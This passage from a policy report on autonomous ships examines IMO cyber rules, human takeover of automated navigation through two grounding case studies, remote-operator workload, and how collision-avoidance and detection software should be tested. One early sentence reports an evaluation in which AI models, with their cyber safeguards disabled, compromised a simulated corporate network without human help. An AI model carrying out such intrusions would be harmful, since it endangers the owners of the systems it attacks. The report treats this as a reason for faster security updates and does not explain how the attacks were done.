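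This timetable is too slow to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network, without human help, in every completed run. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the network simulated a company's systems, not a ship's. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of them exploiting new kinds of weakness. Attackers are already using AI against known weaknesses, which puts ships with old software at risk. An annual survey can still check whether the owner has a working process for updates, but updates should not wait for it. Equipment that connects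 the ship to shore should get urgent security updates within days. The navigation computers behind it need more caution and should be updated one at a time.

### The proposed Maritime Cyber Code

The IMO has started work on a Maritime Cyber Code that would cover ships, port facilities and the connections between them. Its safety committee agreed in 2025 that the code should be goal-based and voluntary. The 27 EU member states and the European Commission then submitted the formal proposal to the Facilitation Committee, which deals with port formalities. That committee accepted the work in March 2026, according to DNV's *IMO’s Facilitation Committee (FAL 50)*, and the safety committee approved the road map in May.

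| Year | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 2026 | After endorsement by the IMO Council, a correspondence group identifies and ranks hazards |
| 2027 | The Facilitation Committee agrees the structure and goals; working groups draft detailed requirements |
| 2028 | The Facilitation Committee finalises the code and the safety committee approves it |
| Afterwards | An experience-building phase, followed by a decision on whether to make the code mandatory |

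The sponsors have a strong case for a common code. States have begun to write their own cyber rules, so a ship could face different rules in each country it visits. Existing IMO instruments mostly predate today's connected ships, and governments disagree on which should cover cybersecurity. The European Commission also cites industry estimates that the average cyberattack cost about $550,000 in 2023 and the average ransom was about $3.2 million.

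There are good reasons to begin with voluntary rules. Shipping is short of people with cyber skills, and binding rules would require many states to train inspectors at once. The proposal's own assessment warns that a surge in certification could delay approvals, that cyber alarms and paperwork could tire crews, and that cyber procedures must not delay firefighting or abandoning ship. A voluntary period would let owners find such problems before port inspectors could detain ships for breaking the rules.

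The argument for binding rules is that the threat already exists, as the sponsors themselves say, and that the owners with the weakest security are the least likely to adopt a voluntary code. Such a code also may not produce much uniformity, particularly since, according to Lloyd's Register's *Significant outcomes from FAL 50*, it should leave room for national and regional requirements.

The IMO has already shown that a cyber rule can be both binding and flexible. At the same March meeting, the Facilitation Committee approved draft amendments that would require governments to protect maritime single windows, the online portals through which ships submit their port paperwork. Governments could choose how to do this under national law, and the text does not prescribe any technology, according to the *IMO FAL 50 Meeting Summary* (2026) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.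 The amendments should enter into force in January 2029 (IMO, 2026). On current plans, governments will therefore have an international duty to secure these portals before shipowners have an equally specific duty to secure the computers that steer their ships.

Amending the ISPS Code might be quicker than waiting for a new code to become mandatory. In 2026 the United States proposed that states consider adding measures to the ISPS Code to address evolving security threats in general, according to *Cyber guidelines and security measures on MSC agenda*, from the international ports association IAPH. The ISPS Code is already largely binding and, under the MASS Code, extends to remote operations centres. However, it was designed mainly to keep dangerous people and objects away from ships, so it would need substantial new text on computers.

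The scope of the proposed Maritime Cyber Code is also unclear. The proposal refers to a "Maritime Digital Ecosystem" that nobody has yet defined, and a remote operations centre is neither a ship nor a port facility. The correspondence group should name these centres explicitly, or they could again fall between two sets of rules.

For crewed ships, keeping a cyber code voluntary for a few years is defensible because officers can usually take over when computers fail. The case for waiting is much weaker for ships that depend on an operator ashore. Few such ships exist so far, and their owners already need individual approval, so binding requirements would place little burden on the rest of the industry. The binding MASS Code is due in 2032, possibly before any binding cyber code. It should therefore contain its own requirements for isolating a compromised remote operations centre and recovering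 control, instead of relying on a footnote that cites rules exempting older ships.

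## Human oversight by masters and remote operators

Recovering control of a ship from an attacker or faulty software depends on someone being ready to take over. The IMO code makes this readiness a general requirement. It says that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", so the crew and remote operators responsible for it should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software.

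### Supervising, verifying, intervening and overriding

The Code expects people to do four things, though it defines only the last of them, overriding.

| Task | What the person does | What the Code calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise | Watches the system and understands its output | Accurate, timely and unambiguous information | An operator sees that the ship is on its route at 12 knots |
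| Verify | Checks an output or decision | Indicators of task status at any time | The operator compares the reported position with radar |
| Intervene | Changes something, perhaps while the software keeps running | Means to give timely input, with feedback where necessary | The operator lowers the ship's speed |
| Override | Takes control from the software or from another operator | Means that are simple, immediate and independent of the system they control | The operator switches off the autopilot and steers by hand |

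A master or remote operator can do one part of oversight well and still fail at another. For example, an operator who watches the screen all night but never compares the displayed position with radar is supervising the ship without verifying where it is.

Under the Code, one human master should be responsible for the ship at any given time, whatever the mode of operation. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, and a master may work from a remote operations centre. But if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be aboard too. Read literally, this wording includes a technician who boards to repair a camera and survivors the ship has just rescued. A master ashore can't travel to a ship in mid-ocean, and under the Code's rescue chapter, survivors are expected to talk to the centre. The binding version should specify who commands the ship in these cases.

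The navigation system should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any change to one, until the master has approved it. The master should also have access to alerts at all times. The safety committee decided that the Code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, according to IMO's report of the May session. An owner with a single master ashore therefore has to decide what happens while the master is asleep. The master could approve some alternative routes beforehand, or several masters could work in shifts.

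### Four conditions for a successful takeover

Human oversight is meant to make automation safe by letting a person correct the software's mistakes. To do that, the person must notice the problem, understand it, and have enough time and working controls to correct it.

A takeover succeeds only if all four conditions hold in the same emergency. If each holds 95% of the time (an invented figure), given that the earlier ones did, the takeover succeeds in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of cases. Perfect controls would raise this only to about 86%, because the other conditions could still fail, for example if the operator doesn't know when to override the system.

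People sometimes manage all four. The pilot of Rosco Poplar noticed the red light and turned the ship away from the reef, and other crews have navigated by eye and radar after their computers crashed. Accident reports rarely cover successes like these, so they can show how oversight fails but not how often. In the two accidents below, trained officers were on the bridge.

### Royal Majesty: nobody noticed

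The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver began to estimate the position by dead reckoning. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Wind and waves gradually pushed the ship off its route. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

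The NTSB says the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, evidently counting from departure. The receiver had chirped for one second in total. After that, its only sign of the problem was the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" on a display about the size of a playing card. The watch officers knew what these meant and read coordinates from the same display every hour to plot on the chart, but all of them testified that they had not seen the abbreviations.

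The ship's other alarms did not help. One was meant to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both estimates used the same compass and speed readings, so the two matched. The depth alarm was set to zero, as it would be in harbour, instead of the usual three metres. At the usual setting, it might have warned the officers up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

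The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position using signals from radio stations on land. The receiver showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

The officers also explained away what they saw and heard. The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at the right time and place. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He acknowledged but did not act on lookouts' reports of a yellow light, then several high red lights that ships in the traffic lanes can't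 normally see, and finally blue and white water dead ahead.

The master was attentive that evening. He telephoned or visited the bridge several times, asked about the buoys, and checked the plotted positions and the radar map. But the plots and the map both relied on the faulty GPS position, and his officers told him that they had seen the buoys, so his checks did almost nothing to verify where the ship was.

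More frequent checks of the same screen would not have helped. The Code provides for people to verify the system's decisions only "as appropriate", so the flag administration should specify what they check, against which independent source, and how often. For a ship near the coast, it could require the operator to take a radar fix every 15 minutes without using the satellite position.

A modern bridge would probably give a clearer warning than Royal Majesty's equipment, which is now more than 30 years old. But clearer warnings are not always enough. Marco Polo's crew acknowledged every alarm and continued sailing.

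### HMNZS Manawanui: noticed but misunderstood

On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui was surveying the seabed off Samoa, about half a nautical mile from a reef and heading towards it at about 6 knots. The officer of the watch tried to turn to starboard, but the ship kept going straight. *Court of Inquiry*, the New Zealand Defence Force's report on the loss, reconstructs what happened from the voyage recorder.

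| Time | Event | Seconds since the failed turn |
|---|---|---|
| 18:14:47 | The officer orders a turn; the thrusters do not follow | 0 |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm starts on the chart display; nobody mentions it | 33 |
| 18:15:57 | The officer tells his supervisor there is "no steering to starboard" | 70 |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern | 116 |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer reaches the bridge | 153 |
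| 18:17:59 | The ship strikes the reef at about 10.7 knots | 192 |
| 18:27:40 | Someone disengages the autopilot, and control returns | 773 |

The New Zealand navy ship's autopilot had been on throughout, but the crew thought something else had gone wrong, ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reported. The inquiry found no evidence of a steering or control failure. All 75 people aboard left the ship safely, but it caught fire, capsized and sank.

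An intervention that takes only partial control of a ship can be more dangerous than none. Manawanui steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push the ship in any direction. To save the ship, the officer tried to make them push backwards and raised the power to 100%. The power increased, but the thrusters kept pushing ahead, so the ship sped up towards the reef.

The first step in the crew's drill for a thruster failure is to take the ship out of autopilot, so following it would have solved the real problem even with the wrong diagnosis. Once someone on the bridge suggested switching off the autopilot, doing so took about six seconds.

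The frequent changes of steering mode help explain how the officer lost track of it. According to the inquiry's reconstruction, the ship had gone from autopilot to hand steering and back twice in the nine minutes before 18:13:08. An automated cargo ship that switches control between software, a remote operator and an officer on board could cause the same confusion.

The Code does not fully deal with this danger. Remote operators should know which systems they can control and where control is being exercised, and that location should be clearly indicated ashore and on board. But even when the display correctly shows "bridge", the officer can't tell from it whether a person or the autopilot is steering. The Code's "indicators of task status" could cover this, and the binding version should make that explicit.

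A computer could also have detected the conflict on Manawanui, because the recorder shows a clear difference between the thruster angle the officer ordered and the actual angle. A message such as "Autopilot is still steering", displayed once the angles had differed for ten seconds, would have appeared about three minutes before the grounding. Switching off the autopilot whenever someone moves the controls firmly would be faster, but an accidental knock could then leave nobody steering the ship, so a prominent message is the safer first step.

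### How much time is ample?

The Code says that people taking over should have "ample time" to establish situational awareness and assume control, but gives no figure. The time left over is

*t* = *d*/*v* − (detection + orientation + manoeuvring),

where *d* is the distance to the danger and *v* is the closing speed. Detection lasts until the person becomes aware of the alert, orientation until they know what to do, and manoeuvring until the ship is clear.

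Suppose the software sends a request for help when an oncoming ship is two nautical miles away and the two ships are closing at 20 knots. They will meet in six minutes, or 360 seconds. The other times in this table are invented.

| Seconds | Operator watching one ship | Operator busy with another ship | Officer asleep in a cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the ships meet | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Detecting the alert | 15 | 105 | 60 |
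| Reaching the controls | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Understanding the situation | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| Manoeuvring clear | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Time left | 75 | −15 | −210 |
| Distance at which the alert must come | 1.6 nautical miles | 2.1 nautical miles | 3.2 nautical miles |

The operator watching one ship has a little over a minute to spare, while the busy operator, with the same software, ship and danger, is 15 seconds too late. The sleeping officer needs a warning at 3.2 nautical miles, but the sensors might not detect a small boat at that distance.

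Orientation is the hardest of these times to estimate. Manawanui's officer told his supervisor about the problem after 70 seconds, but nobody on the bridge understood it for almost another 12 minutes. At a closing speed of 20 knots, a takeover that slow would have to begin more than four nautical miles away, not counting time for the manoeuvre. A calculation based on a typical operator who interprets the problem correctly will therefore be too optimistic.

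The ship can gain time by slowing down as soon as it requests help. If it slows from 12 knots to 6 and the closing speed falls from 20 knots to 14, the same two miles take up to 514 seconds instead of 360. The actual gain is smaller because a large ship takes a while to slow down. The ship should slow down only where that is safe.

An owner should have to measure the human part of the calculation in a simulator, using the centre's own operators and screens. Operators who expect an emergency will be unusually alert, so the test should begin with an hour or more of uneventful sailing. Useful faults to test would include a display that switches from satellite positions to estimates without alerting the operator, as on Royal Majesty, and a control mode that differs from the one the operator expects, as on Manawanui. Each operator should face the faults while supervising one ship, and then while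 supervising the largest number the centre plans to assign. The results should include wrong diagnoses and missed faults as well as the takeover times of operators who succeeded.

The flag administration should base the alert distance on the slowest operators, not the average. It should also be careful with small samples, because if 20 operators each face a fault once and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The Code already calls for remote operators to actively help validate systems in real-case scenarios, so these tests would fit the existing approval process.

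*From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published by the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology (IMarEST) in 2026, argues for tracing each of the Code's requirements to the evidence that supports it and to whoever accepts that evidence. It also warns that assessing each component separately can miss problems in how they work together. For example, the "ample time" requirement depends on the sensors' detection range, which the supplier knows, how quickly the ship turns, which the shipyard knows, and how busy the operators are, which the centre knows. One person in the owner's organisation should be responsible for the whole calculation.

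### Controls that work when someone needs them

An override should be simple to operate, allow someone to take control immediately and not depend on the system it overrides. Independence is the easiest of these properties to lose on a computerised ship. If the computer that runs the navigation software also relays manual steering orders, a computer crash disables both. An administration can test this by freezing the navigation computer at sea, with a crew standing by on board, and asking the operator to turn the ship.

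An override from shore does not work once the link is lost. The Code separately calls for another safe way to operate the ship if its navigation system fails. This may be a person at the steering gear on a crewed ship, but it has to be a separate system if nobody is aboard.

Only one location may have control at a time, but this rule doesn't determine who prevails when an officer on the bridge and an operator ashore disagree. The Code allows someone to override a remote navigation system from any location where control can be exercised, which suggests that the officer could take control without asking the operator. The owner should include an order of priority in the concept of operations. Unless the security plan sets a different order, the person aboard should normally come first, because they may see a danger that the cameras miss.

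### Alerts and handovers

The Code's alert rules are meant to keep people from being overwhelmed by alarms. Each situation should trigger no more than one alert where practicable, with enough information to show the consequences. Only the person in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge its alerts, though other stations may display them. When someone acts on an alert, the other relevant stations should show that action.

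These rules would have improved both ships' alarms. "Satellite position lost; the ship may be several miles off course" is much more useful than "DR". But reducing the number of alerts is also risky, because if the software groups a position fault with a routine sensor warning, the operator may respond only to the sensor warning. The owner should test which alerts the software hides or merges, as well as how many remain.

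Handovers can lose information even when no equipment fails. When Royal Majesty's chief officer handed over the watch, he and the second officer discussed traffic, course, speed and position. The chief officer did not mention that glare had kept him from seeing the buoy, so the second officer did not know that the position was in doubt.

The Code calls for enough time, resources and procedures for a new master or watchkeeper to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship before taking responsibility. A transfer between centres should also synchronise all necessary information without any loss of control. Synchronisation would copy a false position along with the correct data, so the outgoing operator should have to list anything not yet confirmed. The incoming operator should then check the position independently before accepting control.

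In an emergency, a backup operator who has never seen the ship's screens may have only two minutes, which is not enough to become fully familiar with them. The owner should therefore assign backup operators to particular ships in advance and have them practise.

### Why a certificate is not enough

Remote operators need qualifications at STCW level or above and extra training in remote operation, and they must become familiar with each ship assigned to them. If a ship has a crew, the crew and operators should train together for emergencies and system failures. The Code is not entirely consistent about qualifications, because another paragraph provides only that an administration "may" consider STCW standards for roles at a centre.

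A high minimum qualification for operators is sensible, since someone who has never handled a ship may not recognise a dangerous order. But Royal Majesty's officers all held valid certificates, and none had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge, which combines the navigation equipment into one system. The second officer was allowed to keep watch alone after three weeks of on-the-job training. The NTSB listed the officers' inadequate training in the automated features among the probable causes of the ship's grounding.

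The Manawanui case is less simple because the officer of the watch made the mistake despite holding the navy's endorsement for that ship. The commanding officer and the supervisor on the bridge both lacked the endorsement, and the supervisor had not completed all the thruster courses. Training on the particular ship is necessary, but it needs to include practice with confusing faults. Operators should repeat it after any software update that changes how the control modes work.

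A second person is a weak safeguard if they misunderstand the problem in the same way as the first. Manawanui's supervisor responded to the steering problem by suggesting another thruster and then agreeing to go astern. Someone assigned to read out the drill would have been more useful, because the drill's first step dealt with the autopilot.

Saudi Arabia's postponed proposal on human–automation interaction could fill some of these gaps. The Code already refers to human-centred design, clear information and the stress these operations put on people, but it has no specific tests for confusion about which mode the system is in or for excessive trust in the software. These tests would be a good place to start when the committee discusses the experience-building phase later in December.

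### How many ships can one operator supervise?

The Code does not limit how many ships can be overseen from one remote operations centre. The centre needs a separate minimum-manning document for each ship, plus an overall plan for sharing out watches and other tasks. The plan should prevent the same operator from being counted as fully available in several ships' documents. Under the Code, a ship should have only one master at a time, but the Code does not specify whether one person can be master of several ships at once.

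Owners have good reasons to want one person to supervise several ships. A ship in mid-ocean may need no decisions for hours, and an operator with too little to do may stop paying attention. In Norway, one engineer ashore already looks after three ships. Engines are easier to monitor across several ships than traffic is, though, because a slowly rising temperature usually leaves more time to respond than an oncoming ship does.

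The danger is that two ships will need an operator's help at the same time. If each ship needs the operator's full attention for a random 5% of the time, at least two ships in a group of three will need it at once about 0.7% of the time, or roughly ten minutes a day. With ten ships, this rises to 8.6%, or about two hours a day.

This calculation is optimistic because emergencies are not always independent. A storm, satellite interference or a faulty update could affect every ship at once. The Code partly accounts for this by classifying an abnormal situation that involves more than one ship as an alarm. Operators should be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation, which requires someone free to staff it. During an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until it is over.

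An approval should limit the number of ships per operator for each voyage phase instead of setting one ratio for the whole centre. One operator for three ships may be reasonable in open water if another qualified person can take over one of them within a measured time. An operator remotely steering a ship into port should be responsible for only that ship. If the relief operator is ill or already busy, the centre should reduce the number of ships under way or slow them down.

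### Is a remote centre part of the bridge?

The main advantage of letting a flag administration treat a remote operations centre as part of the bridge or machinery space is that STCW's watchkeeping rules may then apply to the operators ashore. Otherwise, an owner could argue that they are not keeping a watch because they work in an office, and so don't need a seafarer's rest hours or a proper handover.

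An operator ashore can't feel the ship move or walk to its steering gear, which is also a practical reason to wait for more experience of these centres, as one delegation urged in May. When Royal Majesty suddenly heeled, the master felt it at his desk and ran to the bridge. After Manawanui grounded, officers looked over the stern and sent people to check for damage.

Both sides can be partly right because people on a bridge have both duties and a view of the ship's surroundings. An administration should apply the duties to the centre from the first day, including those on qualifications, rest and continuous watches. It should require the owner to demonstrate separately for each task that the centre's cameras and sensors are as good as the view from the bridge, including in darkness and bad weather. The Code supports this distinction through its provision that remote operators should not receive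 any task they cannot perform safely and effectively from the centre.

### Constant readiness and the empty bridge

A requirement to be "always" prepared to take over seems to rule out the conditional unmanned bridge that Polaris Shipping and its partners are studying. Supporters of the unmanned bridge can point out that many ships have left their engine rooms unattended at night for decades, with an engineer on call. In quiet open water, a rested officer who responds to a reliable alarm might be more useful than a tired one who has watched an empty sea for four hours.

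But an oncoming ship may require a correct decision within six minutes, which a failed pump rarely does. An officer on call first has to wake up, reach the bridge and adjust to the dark. If the software doesn't recognise the danger, no alarm will sound and the arrangement fails completely, so Royal Majesty could have sailed the whole night without waking anyone.

An officer can be constantly ready while the bridge is empty only if "prepared" means able to take over within a stated time, and if the ship can stay safe by itself for longer than that. If the officer needs seven minutes to wake, reach the bridge and understand the situation, the software must be able to avoid other ships and shallow water for at least that long. It should also call the officer when its assessment of the situation becomes uncertain, without waiting for a confirmed danger.

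The response times Polaris is supplying are the right kind of evidence, but the partners should measure the slowest responses at night as well as the typical ones, and publish both. Until an owner can show that its software reliably detects small, unlit boats far enough away, someone should stay on the bridge wherever such boats are likely.

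## Testing AI that steers or keeps watch

An owner who wants to run a ship with no one on the bridge has to show that the software can detect a small, unlit boat in time and respond appropriately. The code adopted by IMO calls for verification and validation of such systems. Verification proves that a system meets its technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Validation proves that it is effective, dependable and safe in real operation, including in abnormal and adverse conditions.

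Suppose a system must detect a six-metre boat one nautical mile away in daylight. A tester can help verify it by anchoring such a boat at that distance and checking that it appears on the screen. But if the ship's route crosses fishing grounds at night, the system can meet this requirement and still be unsafe. Validation should reveal that the requirement is wrong for that route.

Some engineers use "verification" in a stricter sense than the Code does. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) defines it as proving that every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a requirement, whereas testing checks only selected cases. By that definition, most verification under the Code is testing. A flag administration should therefore ask a supplier of "verified" software whether the software has been proven to meet its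 requirements or only tested against them.

### Four jobs that need different evidence

Software that keeps watch and steers does several jobs, and good results in one are weak evidence of how well it does the others. Detection software is usually learned, meaning developers train it on labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a boat looks like. The software that chooses a manoeuvre may also be learned, or may follow written rules.

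| Job | Typical failure | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Misses a boat, or reports one that isn't there | Share of boats found in time, by type, distance, light and weather |
| Predicting other ships | Expects a ship to hold a course that it changes | Predicted positions compared with recorded ones several minutes later |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | Turns too late, or towards a third ship | Simulated and real encounters, judged against COLREG |
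| Monitoring machinery | Misses a developing fault, or raises repeated false alarms | Records of past breakdowns and faults introduced on purpose |

Software that predicts ships' positions needs testing on ships that change course, because almost any method can predict where a ship on a steady course will be. If a ship making 12 knots turns 30 degrees just after the software makes its prediction, five minutes later it will be about half a nautical mile from the predicted position. Averaging this error with the results from thousands of straight tracks would hide it.

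Machinery faults are hard to test for because serious ones are rare. If an engine bearing fails once in ten years, a fleet of four ships will have about two failures in five years, so developers have to create faults in a test engine or use records from other ships. After the Japanese ferry Soleil's autonomous trial in 2022, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries called fault prediction one of the biggest issues for fully automated vessels, Marine Link reported. On a ship with no engineer aboard, early warning of a breakdown is much more useful than an alarm when it happens, but the Code calls only for measures to detect malfunctions and respond to them.

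Testing each part separately can also miss failures in how working parts interact, as Sitorus and colleagues point out. For example, a detector might lose a boat in spray for ten seconds at a time. If the prediction software treats it as a new boat each time it reappears, the software may never track it long enough to work out its speed.

### Finding small boats in bad weather

A six-metre boat seen side-on from one nautical mile away spans about 0.19 degrees. A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over 20 degrees shows it about 18 pixels wide. Many detectors shrink the image in stages, often by a factor of 32 in total, to pick out larger patterns. By the last stage, the boat is little more than half a cell wide and can become hard to tell from the surrounding waves.

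*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of detection research, describes this loss of small objects. The earlier stages keep more detail, but ripples, reflections, rain and fog easily disturb them. The review recommends combining cameras with infrared, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each added sensor also has weaknesses. Radar works in fog, for instance, but a wooden or fibreglass boat may reflect it poorly.

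The type of detector may also affect accuracy in haze. Single-stage detectors find and classify objects in one pass, which makes them fast enough for the modest computers on many ships. Two-stage detectors first pick out regions that might contain an object, then examine them more closely. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026) explains that single-stage detectors may lose more accuracy in severe haze because they lack this second step. An owner who compares products by their speed in clear weather could easily buy the one that performs worse in fog.

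Suppliers often quote accuracy per image, which can mislead. A detector that finds boats in 80% of images can still miss the same boat for minutes, because fog that hides it in one image will probably hide it in the next. The useful figure is the share of encounters in which the system detected the boat far enough away for the ship, or the officer it calls, to act. Testers should also count false detections, since a ship that swerves to avoid reflections endangers nearby vessels.

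### Rules that need judgment

Parts of COLREG are almost pure geometry. A ship is overtaking another if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the line straight out from that ship's side. When two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. A computer can check both rules from the ships' positions and courses.

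Other parts of COLREG rely on judgment. Action to avoid a collision must be "positive, made in ample time" and show good seamanship, and a ship must always proceed at a safe speed. COLREG sets no numerical limits for these. The ship with right of way must normally hold its course and speed, but may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't giving way, which requires judging what the other officer is doing. Seafarers may also have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

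*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that the collision regulations (COLREGs) were designed for people and that many provisions are ambiguous. It describes checking whether software applies them reliably as a major safety challenge. It also cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor. That finding is a good reason to want software that follows the rules, but the analysis doesn't show how often ships break them without colliding, so testers can't use it to decide how much compliance is enough.

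The Code does not resolve the ambiguity. Under the Code, decisions to change course or speed should be "timely", be based on an assessment of the risk and not create another intolerable risk. The owner and the flag administration have to turn these provisions into criteria a tester can measure.

### One crossing, several defensible answers

Officers judge an encounter by how close two ships will come if neither changes course or speed, and how soon. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a training simulator in which students report both figures, the range at the closest point of approach and the time to it. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **w** is its relative velocity, then

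*t* = −(**r** · **w**)/|**w**|² and *d* = |**r** + *t***w**|,

where *t* is the time to the closest point and *d* the distance between the ships at that moment.

Suppose an automated ship is heading north at 12 knots in open water. Another ship, three nautical miles east and three north of it, is heading west at 12 knots. Then **r** = (3, 3) and **w** = (−12, −12), so *t* = 72/288 = 0.25 hours and *d* = 0. The ships will collide in 15 minutes. The other ship is to starboard, so the automated ship must give way. The table assumes that the other ship holds its course and that every change takes effect immediately.

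| Automated ship's action | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Minutes from now | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.0 | Collision |
| Turns 30° to starboard now | 1.10 | 11.8 | Behind the other ship |
| Slows to 6 knots now | 1.34 | 18.0 | Behind |
| Turns 30° to starboard after 5 minutes | 0.73 | 12.9 | Behind |
| Turns 60° to starboard after 5 minutes | 1.41 | 11.3 | Behind |
| Turns 30° to port now | 1.10 | 20.5 | Ahead |

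Turning to starboard now and slowing down now are both defensible. The turn is easier for the other ship's officer to notice, and under COLREG a change of course alone may be the most effective action if there is enough room. Slowing down is better if there is a reef or a third ship to starboard, although a large ship would take several minutes to lose half its speed. A test that accepts only a starboard turn would fail software for a decision that many good officers might make.

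Judging by distance alone is no better. A port turn gives the same clearance as a starboard turn, but it takes the automated ship across the other's bow, which COLREG requires the give-way ship to avoid if it can. The late 60-degree turn gives the widest clearance, but it starts when the ships are only 2.8 nautical miles apart, after the other ship's officer has spent five minutes unsure whether the automated ship will act.

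A workable test would list in advance the actions that are always wrong, such as the port turn here, and have experienced masters grade the others without knowing whether a person or a computer chose them. Masters will disagree about some cases, which is useful because software whose choices fall within the range of their answers is probably behaving as other ships expect. The administration should not let software steer by itself if its choices regularly fall outside this range, even if it never comes close to a collision.

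### Simulated encounters and searches for failure

A crossing with one other ship is among the simplest traffic situations. The Imazu problem, a well-known set of 22 test encounters, includes cases with up to three other ships. It is useful for comparing products, but developers know the cases and can tune their software to pass them.

Testing every possible case is impossible. If each of three ships can have ten starting positions, ten courses and five speeds, there are 125 million combinations. Simulating them at one per second would take about four years, and varying the weather or letting ships turn partway through would add more cases.

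Sitorus and colleagues therefore use a learning program to search for failures. It controls several other ships by choosing points for them to steer towards, while the collision-avoidance system under test steers its own ship. The program earns rewards for bringing its ships into position to intercept, and the scoring discourages abrupt changes of track, which real ships seldom make. Over many runs it learns which approaches lead to collisions. It receives only what the simulated systems report, so it also keeps a memory of earlier observations to compensate for the missing information.

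The trained program worked on different kinds of encounter and remained effective with another version of the collision-avoidance system. This could help a flag administration, because an independent tester could run the same search on several suppliers' products without seeing their code.

The search finds ways the software can fail but doesn't show how often those failures would occur. A fleet of ships trying to cause a collision is unlike normal traffic, so ten collisions in 1,000 runs do not mean that 1% of real encounters will end in one. Finding no collisions doesn't prove the software is safe either, because the search may have been weak. The tester can check this by planting a known fault in the software, such as making it ignore every third ship, and seeing whether the search finds it.

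Formal verification would remove this doubt for the requirements it can handle. It proves mathematically that no allowed input can make the software break a requirement. This might be practical for a small program with a precise rule, such as never ordering more than ten degrees of rudder at full speed. Sitorus and colleagues describe the method as exhaustive but harder to apply to large systems. For a camera detector, even stating the requirement is difficult, because nobody can define mathematically which images contain a boat.

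### What the Japanese trials measured

The most detailed published figures from a sea trial come from the first stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme. The container ship Suzaku sailed between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay from 26 February to 1 March 2022. The Nippon Foundation's *5th Demonstration Test of Fully Autonomous Ship Navigation Successfully Completed* (2022) called it the first such demonstration in a congested sea area. Marine Link reported that the ship made 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound voyage, and that the consortium's programme director estimated it had avoided 400 to 500 ships. The automatic system was active for 97.4% of the outbound voyage and 99.7% of the return, and the crew overrode it a few times.

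These figures are impressive for an early trial, but they aren't failure rates. The system was inactive for 2.6% of the outbound voyage, or about half an hour in every 20 hours. How much that matters depends on whether it happened in open water or among a fishing fleet, and on whether the crew took over each time as a precaution or to prevent a collision. Even if all 107 manoeuvres had been faultless, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence, or about three bad manoeuvres on a similar voyage.

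The trial also tested the detection software in conditions where it was most likely to do well. Suzaku had 18 cameras, and the supplier, Orca AI, had trained its software on a year of data from the same ship. This was sensible preparation for the voyage, but the trial does not show how the software would perform on another ship with cameras at a different height, off a coast that was not in its training data.

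The second stage covers more varied conditions. The roll-on/roll-off ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 sails a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres between Kushiro and Hitachi, through thick fog and crowds of fishing boats. The passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto works among the islands and heavy traffic of the Seto Inland Sea, but its public demonstration in December 2025 took place in calm water, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. The operator intends to fully use the autonomous functions once the crew know the system better, according to the same report.

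The government's inspection tested whether sensors, route planners and other components worked appropriately. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) announced that all four ships had passed, but it gives no figures for undetected boats, poor manoeuvres or crew takeovers. Japan's transport ministry, which plans to analyse the ships' data, should publish these figures and the conditions in which each failure occurred, because other flag administrations will otherwise learn only that the ships passed.

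### How the developers reply

Developers have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) describes the mix of ships and routes as chosen to gather evidence on crowded coasts, longer passages and bad weather. Varying the conditions is a better use of four ships than running them all on one quiet route.

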